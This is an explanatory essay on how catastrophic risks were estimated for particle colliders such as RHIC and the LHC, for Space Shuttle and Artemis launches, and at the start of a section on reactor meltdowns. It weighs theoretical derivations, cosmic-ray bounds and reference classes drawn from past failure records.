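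In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would collide gold nuclei. A letter to *Scientific American* raised the possibility that it might create black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal history of the dispute, the physicist Frank Wilczek mentioned a second danger in his reply, that the collisions might produce a new form of matter called strangelets. Wilczek thought a disaster implausible, but public concern grew, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the risks. The same fears returned before CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 2008.

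### Three feared events

Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump that also contains many strange quarks, which are heavier. A stable strangelet with negative charge would attract and absorb a nucleus, capture electrons until its charge was negative again, and repeat the process until it had converted the whole planet. One with positive charge would be harmless because it would attract electrons and behave like an atom.

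The second fear was that a collider would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Gravity between particles is normally far too weak for this, but in some theories space has extra dimensions and gravity is much stronger at tiny distances. Physicists expect such a hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off particles (Hawking radiation), though nobody had observed this when the LHC opened. The third fear was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

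Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that a strangelet disaster requires four unlikely conditions. Strange matter must be stable in bulk, small lumps of it must last long enough to do harm, the stable form must have negative charge, and the collider must be able to make one. They calculated a probability for the last condition with a model built for ordinary nuclei. Lower-energy experiments had shown that each extra proton or neutron in a nucleus cuts the chance of its forming by a factor of about 50. Each unit of strangeness cuts it by a further factor of about five. A negative strangelet the size of 20 protons and neutrons would need 18 more of them than the simplest compound nucleus, and 22 strange quarks, so the chance of making one in a single collision is about 0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²², or 1 in 10⁴⁶. Over RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions,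 the chance is about 2 in 10³⁵.

This is a derivation, but its two factors come from measurements, and it assumes they still hold for objects much larger and stranger than anyone has produced. An error in that assumption could matter far more than an error in the arithmetic. The reviewers therefore also looked for evidence that depended less on theory.

### Collisions that have already happened

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. If high-energy collisions could destroy planets or stars, cosmic rays should have destroyed many already.

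In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimated how many collisions at least as energetic as the LHC's cosmic rays have already caused on Earth. When a cosmic-ray proton hits a stationary one, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward, so to match an LHC collision it needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, some 14,000 times the energy of a proton in the LHC's beams. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ particles with at least that energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. Multiplying by the Earth's surface area (5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres) and its age (4.5 billion years) gives more than 3 × 10²² hits. The LHC was expected to produce about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of its two largest detectors, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on Earth.

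The Earth's survival therefore suggests that the whole LHC programme has at most about a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, which lowers the bound to about 1 in a billion. Counting all the stars in the visible universe lowers it to 1 in 10³¹.

These bounds are the ratio m/n from the urn model, where m is the number of planned collisions and n is the number of past ones. Physics justifies measuring exposure in collisions, because a collision between two protons at a given energy is the same kind of event today as it was three billion years ago. A billion dollars of economic output is not comparable across time in this way.

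The bounds are still a little looser than they look. In a later note in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent explains that if the risk were exactly at such a bound, the record would contain one disaster on average, with a 37% chance of containing none. An analyst who wanted 95% confidence would have to triple the bound.

For vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees. A bubble that started anywhere in the part of the past visible to us would have reached us by now, so every collision there counts as evidence of safety. They estimated that 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there at RHIC's energy, which puts the risk from RHIC below 2 in 10³⁶. Counting only nuclei about as heavy as gold weakens the bound to 2 in 10²⁶.

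But nobody could survive a bubble's arrival to record it, so survivorship bias affects this evidence more than any other. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to correct for it. They reasoned that if bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using estimates of when habitable planets formed, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such catastrophes strike any given place less than about once in a billion years. Jaffe and colleagues had claimed that natural collisions would cause disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below 1 in 10¹² a year.

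Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that, at a constant rate of catastrophe, a planet's chance of surviving a given period does not depend on when it formed. The date is informative only if an early catastrophe would also have stopped the planet from forming. That is implausible for strangelets or black holes, as Kent says, but a bubble of decayed vacuum would have done so. Tegmark and Bostrom's argument therefore looks sounder for vacuum decay, which is where they need it most, because for the other two dangers they could also point to the survival of other planets. Kent's second objection, that the factor of 1,000 shrinks to 10 under conservative assumptions, is harder to answer. It would raise the bound to 1 in 10¹⁰ a year.

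### Fast debris and slow debris

The cosmic-ray argument has a larger gap. Two collider beams meet head-on, so anything they create may be almost at rest, whereas a cosmic ray hits a stationary target and its debris flies off at nearly the speed of light. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could stop and grow, so a planet could survive billions of fast ones and still be vulnerable to a single slow one.

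Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon as evidence because it has no atmosphere and has iron in its surface. They assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to survive there than at RHIC. They then had to decide which lunar collisions resembled RHIC's closely enough to count.

| Lunar collisions counted | Upper bound on disaster over RHIC's planned ten years |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in 100 billion |
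| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 in a million |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | No bound |

The closest match to RHIC gives no protection because very few cosmic rays are both that heavy and that energetic. The sample is too small, as it was for the airline with forty flights. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the first row because theory implied that strangelets form more readily at lower energies and that iron is nearly as good as gold for making them. Their choice was reasonable, but it made the evidence from the Moon depend on the theory it was supposed to check.

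Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for natural collisions that would leave slow debris. Cosmic rays sometimes collide head-on in space, as beams do in a collider. Any slow strangelets they made would drift with the surrounding gas, end up in new stars, convert those stars to strange matter and probably blow them up.

Let p be the chance that one RHIC collision makes a slow strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that the gas that forms a star like the Sun would have gathered about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets in 10 billion years. A typical galaxy has about 25 billion stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × p stars a year in such a galaxy. Astronomers see fewer than five supernovae there per thousand years, and would have noticed a new kind that was half as common. So p is less than 10⁻¹⁹, and the risk over RHIC's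 ten years is less than 2 in 100 million.

This bound also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second, but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, could do harm at RHIC without having any observable effect on stars. Jaffe and colleagues thought this contrived but conceded that, in the worst case, observation alone gives no fully satisfactory limit. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, emphasised that such gaps do not weaken the theoretical arguments against strangelets.

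The bound also weakens quickly at higher energies, because higher-energy cosmic rays are rarer. Dar and colleagues estimated that the safety margin for lead collisions at the LHC was about 50,000 times smaller than for RHIC, which would raise the bound from 2 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. They recommended finding a better argument before the LHC opened.

Much of that argument rests on results from RHIC. Ellis and colleagues report that particles emerged from its collisions in the proportions expected from a furnace at around 1.6 trillion degrees. Strangelets would melt at such temperatures, and LHC collisions would be at least as hot, with protons and neutrons spread more thinly. Collisions between copper nuclei, which are similar in size to iron nuclei, fitted the same pattern, which supported using iron as a stand-in for gold. The assumptions of 1999 passed this test, but physicists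 could run it only by operating RHIC.

### Black holes and dense stars

The argument for dismissing the risk from black holes changed more. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues calculated that RHIC would fall short of the conditions for producing one by a factor of at least 10²², and called a collider that came close "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Theorists soon realised that the LHC might produce black holes if extra dimensions exist. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how the defence then shifted: a CERN group argued in 2003 that the black holes would evaporate, and in 2008 physicists added a more complicated argument in case they did not. This history shows how quickly a confident argument from theory can lose one of its premises, although, as the same work acknowledges, it does not show that the LHC was dangerous.

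In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) assumed that microscopic black holes would not evaporate. Most of the holes would start with an electric charge, and electrical forces would slow them. The Earth would stop charged holes made by cosmic rays if they had up to about 7,000 times the mass of a proton, and the Sun would stop heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence against any danger from charged holes. But a neutral hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through either.

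Giddings and Mangano therefore turned to white dwarfs, the dense remnants of stars, which could stop even neutral holes. How fast a hole grows depends on the distance beyond which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun will last. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be over a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance.

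They assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the star. Neutron stars, which are denser still, gave them a further, less certain check. Strong magnetic fields keep most high-energy cosmic rays away from a neutron star's surface, so they had to rely on black holes made elsewhere, such as in a companion star, and on assumptions about what cosmic rays consist of. They gave no probability of disaster and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

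Derivation is most convincing here because the argument covers each case that the theory leaves open. But the argument does not automatically apply to a more powerful collider. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. They ruled out stable charged black holes, but could not rule out neutral ones in some six-dimensional theories without more data on cosmic rays or stars.

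### How small a bound is small enough

Kent mainly criticized how people used these numbers. With six billion people then alive, a bound of 2 in 100 million allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the three lunar bounds, 1 in 100,000, allows for up to 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

Kent also compared the bounds with British policy on radioactive waste, which allows a yearly risk of about one in a million of an accident that kills a handful of people. The same standard would require a yearly risk well below 1 in 10¹⁵ for an accident that kills everyone. Even Tegmark and Bostrom's figure is a thousand times too high to meet that standard.

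De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The objection has some merit, since a bound is only an upper limit on the risk, and Kent agrees that the true risk may be zero. But anyone who offers the bound alone as reassurance must be willing to accept a risk of that size. Some of the physicists had carelessly offered bounds in this way. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase the reviewers withdrew after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, although their bound allowed a better-than-even chance of destruction over that period.

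Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable risks before an experiment and to involve experts with no stake in it. The LHC review did not meet that standard, because four of its five authors worked at CERN.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a problem that applies to any very small probability. A safety report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Readers need the chance of catastrophe overall, including the possibility that the argument is flawed. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the relation is:

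P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

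To estimate that chance, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, model and calculations. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected four to eight. A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

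If calculation errors are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate, the probability that the whole argument holds is P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C), where T means the theory is adequate, M means the model is adequate, and C means the calculations are correct. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk Dar and colleagues reported.

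### Which failures to count

The correction needs a figure for how often arguments fail, and Ord and colleagues took theirs from a record of past cases. A study of MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers, had found that journals retracted 6.3 papers in every 100,000. The study used a statistical model to estimate that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues used this to argue that a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was, if anything, optimistic.

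So the method for correcting a derived probability has a reference class problem too. In the worked example, the overall risk would be about 1 in 16 million using the raw retraction rate and 1 in 100,000 using the top of the adjusted range. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that physics may be less prone to error than medicine, and that many flawed papers are never retracted. The second point is a good reason to raise the rate, but it does not establish by how much.

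Papers on collider safety are a closer match than medical papers, and they often contain errors. Besides the misjudged reassurances, these include a factor-of-two mistake in the 2003 paper, which Kent had to correct. Sokolov and Pshirkov also found that a simplification by Giddings and Mangano could undercount the black holes trapped in the Earth by 30 to 50%. If any error makes an argument "flawed", the chance of a flaw is much higher than one in a thousand. But none of these errors made a disaster likely, so under that definition the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be much lower. An analyst therefore has to use the same definition of a flaw when choosing both probabilities.

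No comparable record supports the second number. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without further argument. That seems too pessimistic. Jaffe and colleagues point out that a gap in the astronomical evidence does not make a collider more likely to produce a strangelet. The other reasons for doubting that strangelets exist would remain, and most physicists would put the chance far below 0.15% for those reasons alone.

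One objection to the correction is that extra uncertainty could just as easily lower the estimated risk. Ord and colleagues agree that it could in general, but when a report puts the risk at one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. For the same reason, doubts about an argument that puts a risk near 100% should lower the estimate. Another objection is that the correction never ends, since every new argument may also be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument still reduces the remaining doubt. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of failure, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

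They also apply the correction to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the reported estimate of one in a billion should stand, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million. They say the method doesn't forbid harmless acts such as dropping a pencil, because not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world.

The reply about independent arguments is the most useful in practice, and Giddings and Mangano's layered case shows how it can work. But Kent warns that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about strangelets are not fully independent, because the astronomical bounds also rely on theory. New measurements can help more than another calculation from the same premises. Ellis and colleagues expected the LHC's first thousand collisions between lead nuclei to provide an initial test of the furnace model, and Kent had suggested a cautious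 programme of such tests for RHIC before it ran at full strength.

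## Space Shuttle boosters: which past rockets count

Physicists had to assess the risk of a particle collider disaster from theory and from collisions in space, because nobody had seen one happen. By the mid-1980s, rocket engineers knew of more than a hundred rocket failures, yet estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Much of the disagreement was about which earlier rockets were relevant.

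The Shuttle was NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft, which flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two solid rocket boosters, long steel tubes packed with solid fuel, helped lift it for the first two minutes. In January 1986, on the 25th flight, hot gas leaked from a joint between two sections of one booster and burned a hole in the main fuel tank (*Engineering & Science*, a California Institute of Technology magazine, 1987). The Shuttle, *Challenger*, broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died.

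In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared how people at NASA had estimated the risk beforehand. Working engineers put the risk higher than managers, whose figures were very low. Feynman pointed out that if the risk were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

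### Narrowing the record

Louis Ullian was the range safety officer, responsible for protecting people on the ground from rockets that go off course. NASA wanted the Shuttle to launch space probes powered by plutonium, and Ullian chaired a panel that studied whether an accident could spread the plutonium. To estimate how often a booster would fail, he looked at all previous rocket flights. About 1 in 25 had failed (121 of nearly 2,900).

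Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be a more reasonable failure rate for mature rockets. New rockets often fail on their first few flights because of design errors, and an error that engineers have found and fixed should not destroy a later rocket. That is a good reason to leave out early flights when judging a rocket with a long record, but less clearly so for the Shuttle's boosters. They had flown only 48 times (two on each flight) before *Challenger*'s last launch, so nobody could be sure that all their design errors had been found.

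Feynman thought that special care in choosing and inspecting parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. This is also sensible, since some failures come from bad parts, but he cites no group of carefully inspected rockets that had achieved such a rate. The figure of 1 in 100 therefore rests partly on a judgement about how much care helps, unlike the figure of 1 in 25, which is a count. All these figures are for one booster, and the Shuttle has two, so the risk of a booster failure on a Shuttle flight is about twice as high.

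NASA officials wanted to go further and set aside the whole record because it came from unmanned rockets. In a February 1985 safety study for the plutonium missions, they wrote that a crewed rocket's chance of success is "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

It is reasonable to distinguish manned from unmanned rockets, because people take more care over a rocket that carries a crew. But counting only manned rockets leaves almost no data. Before the Shuttle, American astronauts had all flown on liquid-fuelled rockets, so the record of crewed flight contained no large solid boosters. Even if we include the liquid-fuelled rockets, the United States had launched crews only about 45 times by February 1985. It had lost none of them in flight, but that rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 15. NASA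 would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss to support a risk of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence.

The officials added that crewed programmes had come to rely on engineering judgement instead of numerical probabilities because their success rate had historically been high. Feynman called this inconsistent, because the officials refused to estimate reliability from history but then appealed to it. In effect, they had chosen crewed flights as their reference class without working out how little such a short record could prove. Feynman also asked why, if judgement was to replace statistics, the managers' judgement was so far from that of their own engineers.

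Jones (2018), of NASA's Ames Research Center, traces the problem to the Apollo programme of the 1960s, when NASA abandoned risk analysis. NASA then designed the Shuttle on the assumption that good engineering would make it very safe. Jones considers that decision the ultimate cause of both Shuttle accidents.

There is also some direct evidence that unmanned rockets were relevant. In *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, Williams, Ross and Nieberding draw on 54 case studies of failures and other serious incidents involving launch vehicles, spacecraft, aircraft and ground systems. They conclude that human mistakes, such as too little testing of the whole system, caused far more of the failures than faulty hardware did, and that the kinds of mistake were much the same in every type of system. Their cases are not a random sample, and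 they classified the causes using their own judgement. But if they are right, carrying a crew makes a rocket safer only if it makes people much less likely to make those mistakes.

### Near misses that NASA counted as successes

Feynman granted that nobody could measure a risk as small as 1 in 100,000, because engineers would see only perfect flights. But a much larger risk should also produce near failures, and the Shuttle's boosters had produced several. On some earlier flights, hot gas had eroded or blown past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the booster's sections.

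Astronomers use asteroids that narrowly miss the Earth as evidence of how often others will hit it, but NASA officials treated their own near misses as evidence of safety because the flights had ended well. After one flight, they noted that an O-ring had eroded to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the O-ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The beam was not supposed to crack at all, so it has no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. Nobody understood why some joints eroded and others did not, so nobody could rule out that the next erosion would be three times deeper.

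NASA had a mathematical model of O-ring erosion. It used physics to calculate the heat reaching the ring, then assumed that the depth of erosion varied as the 0.58 power of that heat, the exponent that best fit measurements on a similar material. Some of those measurements were twice the fitted value and others half of it, so erosion twice as deep as the model predicted would have been unremarkable, even before allowing for other errors. Feynman objected to believing the model's predictions, though not to fitting a curve this way.

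### Sixteen engine failures

The Shuttle also had three liquid-fuel main engines, and Feynman estimated their reliability from their own record. By 1986 they had run for about 250,000 seconds in total, mostly on test stands, and had failed seriously about 16 times. A mission takes about 500 seconds of firing, so that running time equals about 500 missions by a single engine.

Counting all 16 failures gives a rate of 1 in 31 per engine per mission. But 13 of them happened in the first 125,000 seconds, and engineers had probably solved many of the problems behind them. Counting only the second half, which had three failures, gives 1 in 83. Feynman allowed for still more improvement and guessed that there would be at least one surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives 1 in 500.

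He offered 1 in 500 as a floor, because it left out problems that engineers knew about and had not yet solved. A Shuttle has three engines but could survive some failures of a single one, so he kept the same floor for the whole mission. Others put the total risk from the engines at very different levels:

| Who made the estimate | Risk from the main engines |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
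| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

No main engine ever destroyed a Shuttle. With three engines on each of 135 flights, Feynman's rate of 1 in 500 predicts about 0.8 failures and a 44% chance of none. The outcome is therefore compatible with his estimate and with all the lower ones.

The engine record also depended on what counted as a failure. For civil aircraft engines, the Federal Aviation Administration counted any crack in a turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many of the blades in one of the engine's fuel pumps, and eventually decided to count only a blade that had broken completely. Feynman noted that no engine had yet failed by that definition. He accepted that the change might be justified if cracks always grew slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but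 the main evidence for this was that three engines had run for a long time with a few cracked blades.

### Outside reviews and NASA's own hindsight

NASA could have compared its figure with outside estimates. In 1983, three years before the accident, Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier reviewed the risk from the boosters using the record of earlier solid rockets. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives their result as 1 in 35 for a Shuttle flight. It also lists another early analysis, known as Wiggins, that put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. After the accident, the statisticians Harry Martz and William Zimmer used data from five military rocket programmes and estimated the risk at about 1 in 60.

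For the boosters, whether to use the record of past rockets mattered far more than which rockets to count. Ullian, Weatherwax and Colglazier, and Martz and Zimmer all chose different rockets, and a critic could question each selection. Yet their results, together with the adjusted figures for mature and carefully inspected rockets, differ by a factor of only about five. Management set the record aside altogether, which changed the estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

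When the Shuttle was about to retire, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) estimated how dangerous its earlier flights had been. The study combined NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of losing the vehicle from the failure rates of its parts, with what engineers had learned in 30 years of flying. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight. An earlier version of the study gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16 and 1 in 90 by the end, according to *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), which relied on a newspaper report.

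Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely fell as NASA gained experience over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then dropped after each accident. Benjamin and colleagues report that the redesign after *Challenger* cut the risk by about 40%. In the late 1990s, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, more debris began to hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%. In 2003 a piece of that foam broke a hole in the wing of *Columbia*, which was lost with its crew of seven. Changes after that accident cut the risk by about 35%.

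Before *Columbia*, NASA's assessments had increasingly understated the shuttle's risk. One from 1998 put it at 1 in 234. By July 2005, when flights were about to resume, the agency's figure was 1 in 100, according to The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005).

Benjamin and colleagues also estimated the risk that analysts would have calculated in a detailed assessment just before *Challenger*'s last flight, using what was known then. The analysts would have arrived at about a fifth of the true risk (roughly 1 in 50 if the true risk was 1 in 10), mainly because they would have underestimated the dangers that destroyed *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

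The Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time". That may be fair for the foam, but not for the overall risk. With two boosters on each flight, Ullian's broadest count implies a risk of about 1 in 13, close to the 1 in 12 that NASA calculated 30 years later. The match is partly luck, since the later figure includes the foam as well as the boosters. But the broad record did show that new rockets fail in ways their designers have not thought of, which a list of known faults could not show.

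The retrospective figures, including the 1 in 10, are estimates rather than observed rates. They imply that NASA should have expected 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, but only one occurred. That result does not seriously conflict with the estimates, which imply about a one in four chance of losing no more than one.

### How the booster estimates fared

One booster failed in 270 booster-flights over the whole programme. The table below compares this rate with several estimates, treating each as the chance that a single booster fails. The calculations are new. NASA redesigned the joints after that failure, so the table also shows the first 50 booster-flights separately.

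| Chance of failure per booster | Failures expected in first 50 | Chance of exactly one | Failures expected in all 270 | Chance of exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 (all rockets) | 2 | 27% | 10.8 | 0.02% |
| 1 in 50 (mature rockets) | 1 | 37% | 5.4 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 (special care) | 0.5 | 31% | 2.7 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.27 | 21% |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.0005 | 0.05% | 0.003 | 0.3% |

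Of the estimates people defended at the time, 1 in 100 fits the record of the whole programme best. A rate of 1 in 1,000, which Feynman thought was probably unattainable, fits slightly better. The rate for all rockets fits even worse than management's figure, because it predicts about 11 failures.

The order is quite different before the redesign. The three estimates that start from the record all do well, with 1 in 50 slightly ahead. Each is at least 500 times better than management's figure at predicting what happened. This is probably the fairer comparison, since the engineers were judging the boosters as they stood in 1986, not the ones NASA built after finding out what was wrong.

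But it is biased too. The accident prompted the redesign, so the period before the redesign was bound to contain at least one failure. Someone scoring the estimates the day before *Challenger*'s launch would have had 48 booster-flights and no failures. Under management's figure that record was almost certain, while under 1 in 50 it had a 38% chance. So even testing a reference class depends on which flights the tester includes.

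Even with that uncertainty, the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is not plausible, because at that rate the chance of even one failure in the entire programme was about 1 in 370. The outcome does not show whether 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 was the better choice, or whether the 1 in 25 rate for all rockets was right for a new booster until it had proved reliable.

### The first flights of a new rocket

Some NASA analysts have since taken a position close to that last one. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) observe that new rockets fail far more often than probabilistic risk assessments predict, because these assessments usually describe a mature vehicle. They count only the first two flights of each new rocket, whereas the adjustment for mature rockets discards early failures. They found 15 failures in 151 such launches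 since 1980, or about 1 in 10, with a 90% confidence range from 1 in 16 to 1 in 7.

That figure depends on two definitions. A rocket counts as new if it is a fresh design or an existing model with a significant change, such as a different engine or upper stage. A developer counts only if it has at least five successful launches. Both rules make sense for NASA, which has long experience and often reuses hardware. But they probably lower the failure rate, because a modified old rocket is likely to be safer than an entirely new one, and beginners are likely to fail more often.

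Cross and Vesely then estimated the risk for a hypothetical rocket with three liquid engines and two solid boosters in its first stage and two more liquid engines above. They combined the early failure rates of each kind of part and got 1 in 7.5. The estimate falls to 1 in 14 after one flight without failure and to 1 in 75 after ten. Each success adds about seven to the denominator, as it would under a beta prior whose parameter *a*, the number of imaginary failures, is about 0.15, or roughly a seventh.

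A developer can also claim credit for parts that have flown on other rockets. In one example, this lowers the estimated risk on the first flight from 13.4% to 9%. How much credit to give is a matter of judgement, and some of the failure rates for parts are based on very few failures, such as one among 161 solid motors.

NASA faced the same choice before Artemis II, which was to send four astronauts around the Moon on only the second flight of its Space Launch System rocket. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that the agency had put the chance of losing the Orion capsule on the uncrewed first flight in 2022 at 1 in 125. In March 2026 it declined to give a figure for the second flight. Wall (2026), in *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?*, describes reporters pressing John Honeycutt, chair of the mission management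 team, for one.

Honeycutt replied that new rockets had failed on about half their first flights, while a programme that launches regularly might expect to fail about 1 time in 50 on its second or third. The risk for Artemis II fell somewhere in between, because more than three years had passed since the first flight.

His figure of one in two for a first flight is five times the rate that Cross and Vesely found, probably because he included the early decades of rocketry. The American Thor rocket, for example, failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, according to Benjamin and colleagues. All these figures are for failed missions, not crew deaths, and a crew can sometimes escape from a failing rocket.

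Honeycutt doubted that anyone understood what the calculated risks meant. He said that NASA's models ranked strikes by tiny meteoroids and orbital debris as the biggest single danger, but the last two disasters had begun during the climb to orbit. Two accidents to a different vehicle are weak evidence against a model, but his doubt was reasonable because models of the Shuttle had ranked its dangers wrongly.

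NASA publishes limits on the risk to crews. Its inspector general reported in March 2026 that the thresholds for the first two Artemis Moon landings are 1 in 40 for operations at the Moon and 1 in 30 for the whole mission. For comparison, Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk* gives 1 in 10 for the Apollo missions, and Wall gives 1 in 200 for a 210-day commercial flight to the International Space Station. A threshold is the level of risk NASA will accept, so showing that a mission meets it still depends on an estimate of the mission's risk.

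Accounts of the inspector general's report give two "actual" risks for the Shuttle. Spaceflight Now gives 1 in 70, which is about the rate of two losses in 135 flights. Wall quotes 1 in 10 for the early flights, when managers believed the risk was 1 in 100. Someone planning the first Moon landing with a new lander should pay more attention to the figure for early flights.

Artemis II lifted off on 1 April 2026 (The Planetary Society, *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?*). Many people had worried about Orion's heat shield, which had come back from the first flight with cracks and divots. Unlike the officials who accepted eroded O-rings, NASA spent more than a year looking for the cause and changed the capsule's return path, though some critics thought this was not enough. The crew returned safely, and NASA (2026) confirmed in October that the shield had performed as expected. One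 success is weak evidence about the rocket's risk. It favours a risk of 1 in 50 over one of 1 in 2 by a factor of about two, and barely distinguishes 1 in 50 from 1 in 14.

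## Nuclear meltdowns: the calculated rate and the accident record

A reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release large amounts of radioactivity. In the early 1970s nobody could estimate the chance of a meltdown by counting failures, as Ullian later did for rocket boosters. American commercial reactors of the usual water-cooled type had run for only about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), and none had melted. That record was long enough to rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1 in 67 per reactor-year.

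Engineers therefore calculated the meltdown rate from the failures of parts. They still had to choose data, but the data described pumps, valves and operators instead of whole reactors.

### Calculating a meltdown rate

Probabilistic risk assessment divides a rare accident, such as a core melt, into steps that are common enough to have their own records, such as a pump failing to start. NASA also came to use this method for the Shuttle.

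In an example with invented figures, a cooling pipe breaks once in 100 reactor-years. The analyst draws an event tree, which starts from the break and branches wherever a safety measure could work or fail.

| After the pipe breaks | Outcome | Frequency per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
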